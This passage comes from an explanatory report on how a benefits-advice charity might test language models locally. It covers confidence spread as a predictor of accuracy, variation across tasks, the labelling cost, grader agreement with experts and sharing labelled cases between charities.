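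Asking a model how well it expected to do was useless for the smaller models and moderately informative for GPT-4o. The best sign of success was how widely the model's probabilities varied between people. If a model gives nearly everyone a 30% chance of diabetes, it probably can't tell who has it. Across the 31 main tasks, this spread explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's success but only 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. The charity could test this by asking a model how likely each of several hundred claimants is to qualify for a benefit. Very similar answers would be a warning, but a wide spread could also come from confident mistakes.

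How well a model predicted one fact about a group of people was also a weak guide to how well it predicted another. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's results was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. A model that predicts claimants' incomes well may therefore be poor at predicting who will miss an appointment. Ren and colleagues recommend their method for choosing which uses to investigate first and say it can't replace labelled cases when the stakes are high.

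### Whether local testing costs too much

The main objection to domain-specific testing is that it takes a lot of work, while using general benchmark scores takes almost none. If three advisers each spend ten minutes on each of 200 cases, labelling takes 100 hours, and a new model may come out before they finish.

The charity can reuse the same labelled cases to test later models, so it has to do much of the work only once. NOHARM's experts rated the possible actions once, and an automatic grader then compared the advice of 45 language models and four clinical systems with those ratings. The grader agreed with physicians (κ = 0.80) about as much as the physicians agreed with each other (0.78). The charity would have to check its own grader in the same way.

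The charity can reduce the cost further by using general scores to rule out weak models and testing only two or three. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small open models and use the smallest one that works. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, so the test results stay valid for longer than they might with a commercial service.

Each time the charity picks the model with the best result on the same 200 cases, it may favour one that happens to suit those cases. It should therefore replace some of the cases regularly, which it will have to do anyway as the benefit rules change.

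Ruling out rare, serious errors still takes a lot of work. Few charities could label 3,000 cases alone, but several that give the same kind of advice could share the labelling. A charity working alone could have advisers keep checking every reply about evictions or appeals. The objection that testing takes too much work is stronger when a model only sorts enquiries into folders, because staff would notice most mistakes and could correct them easily.
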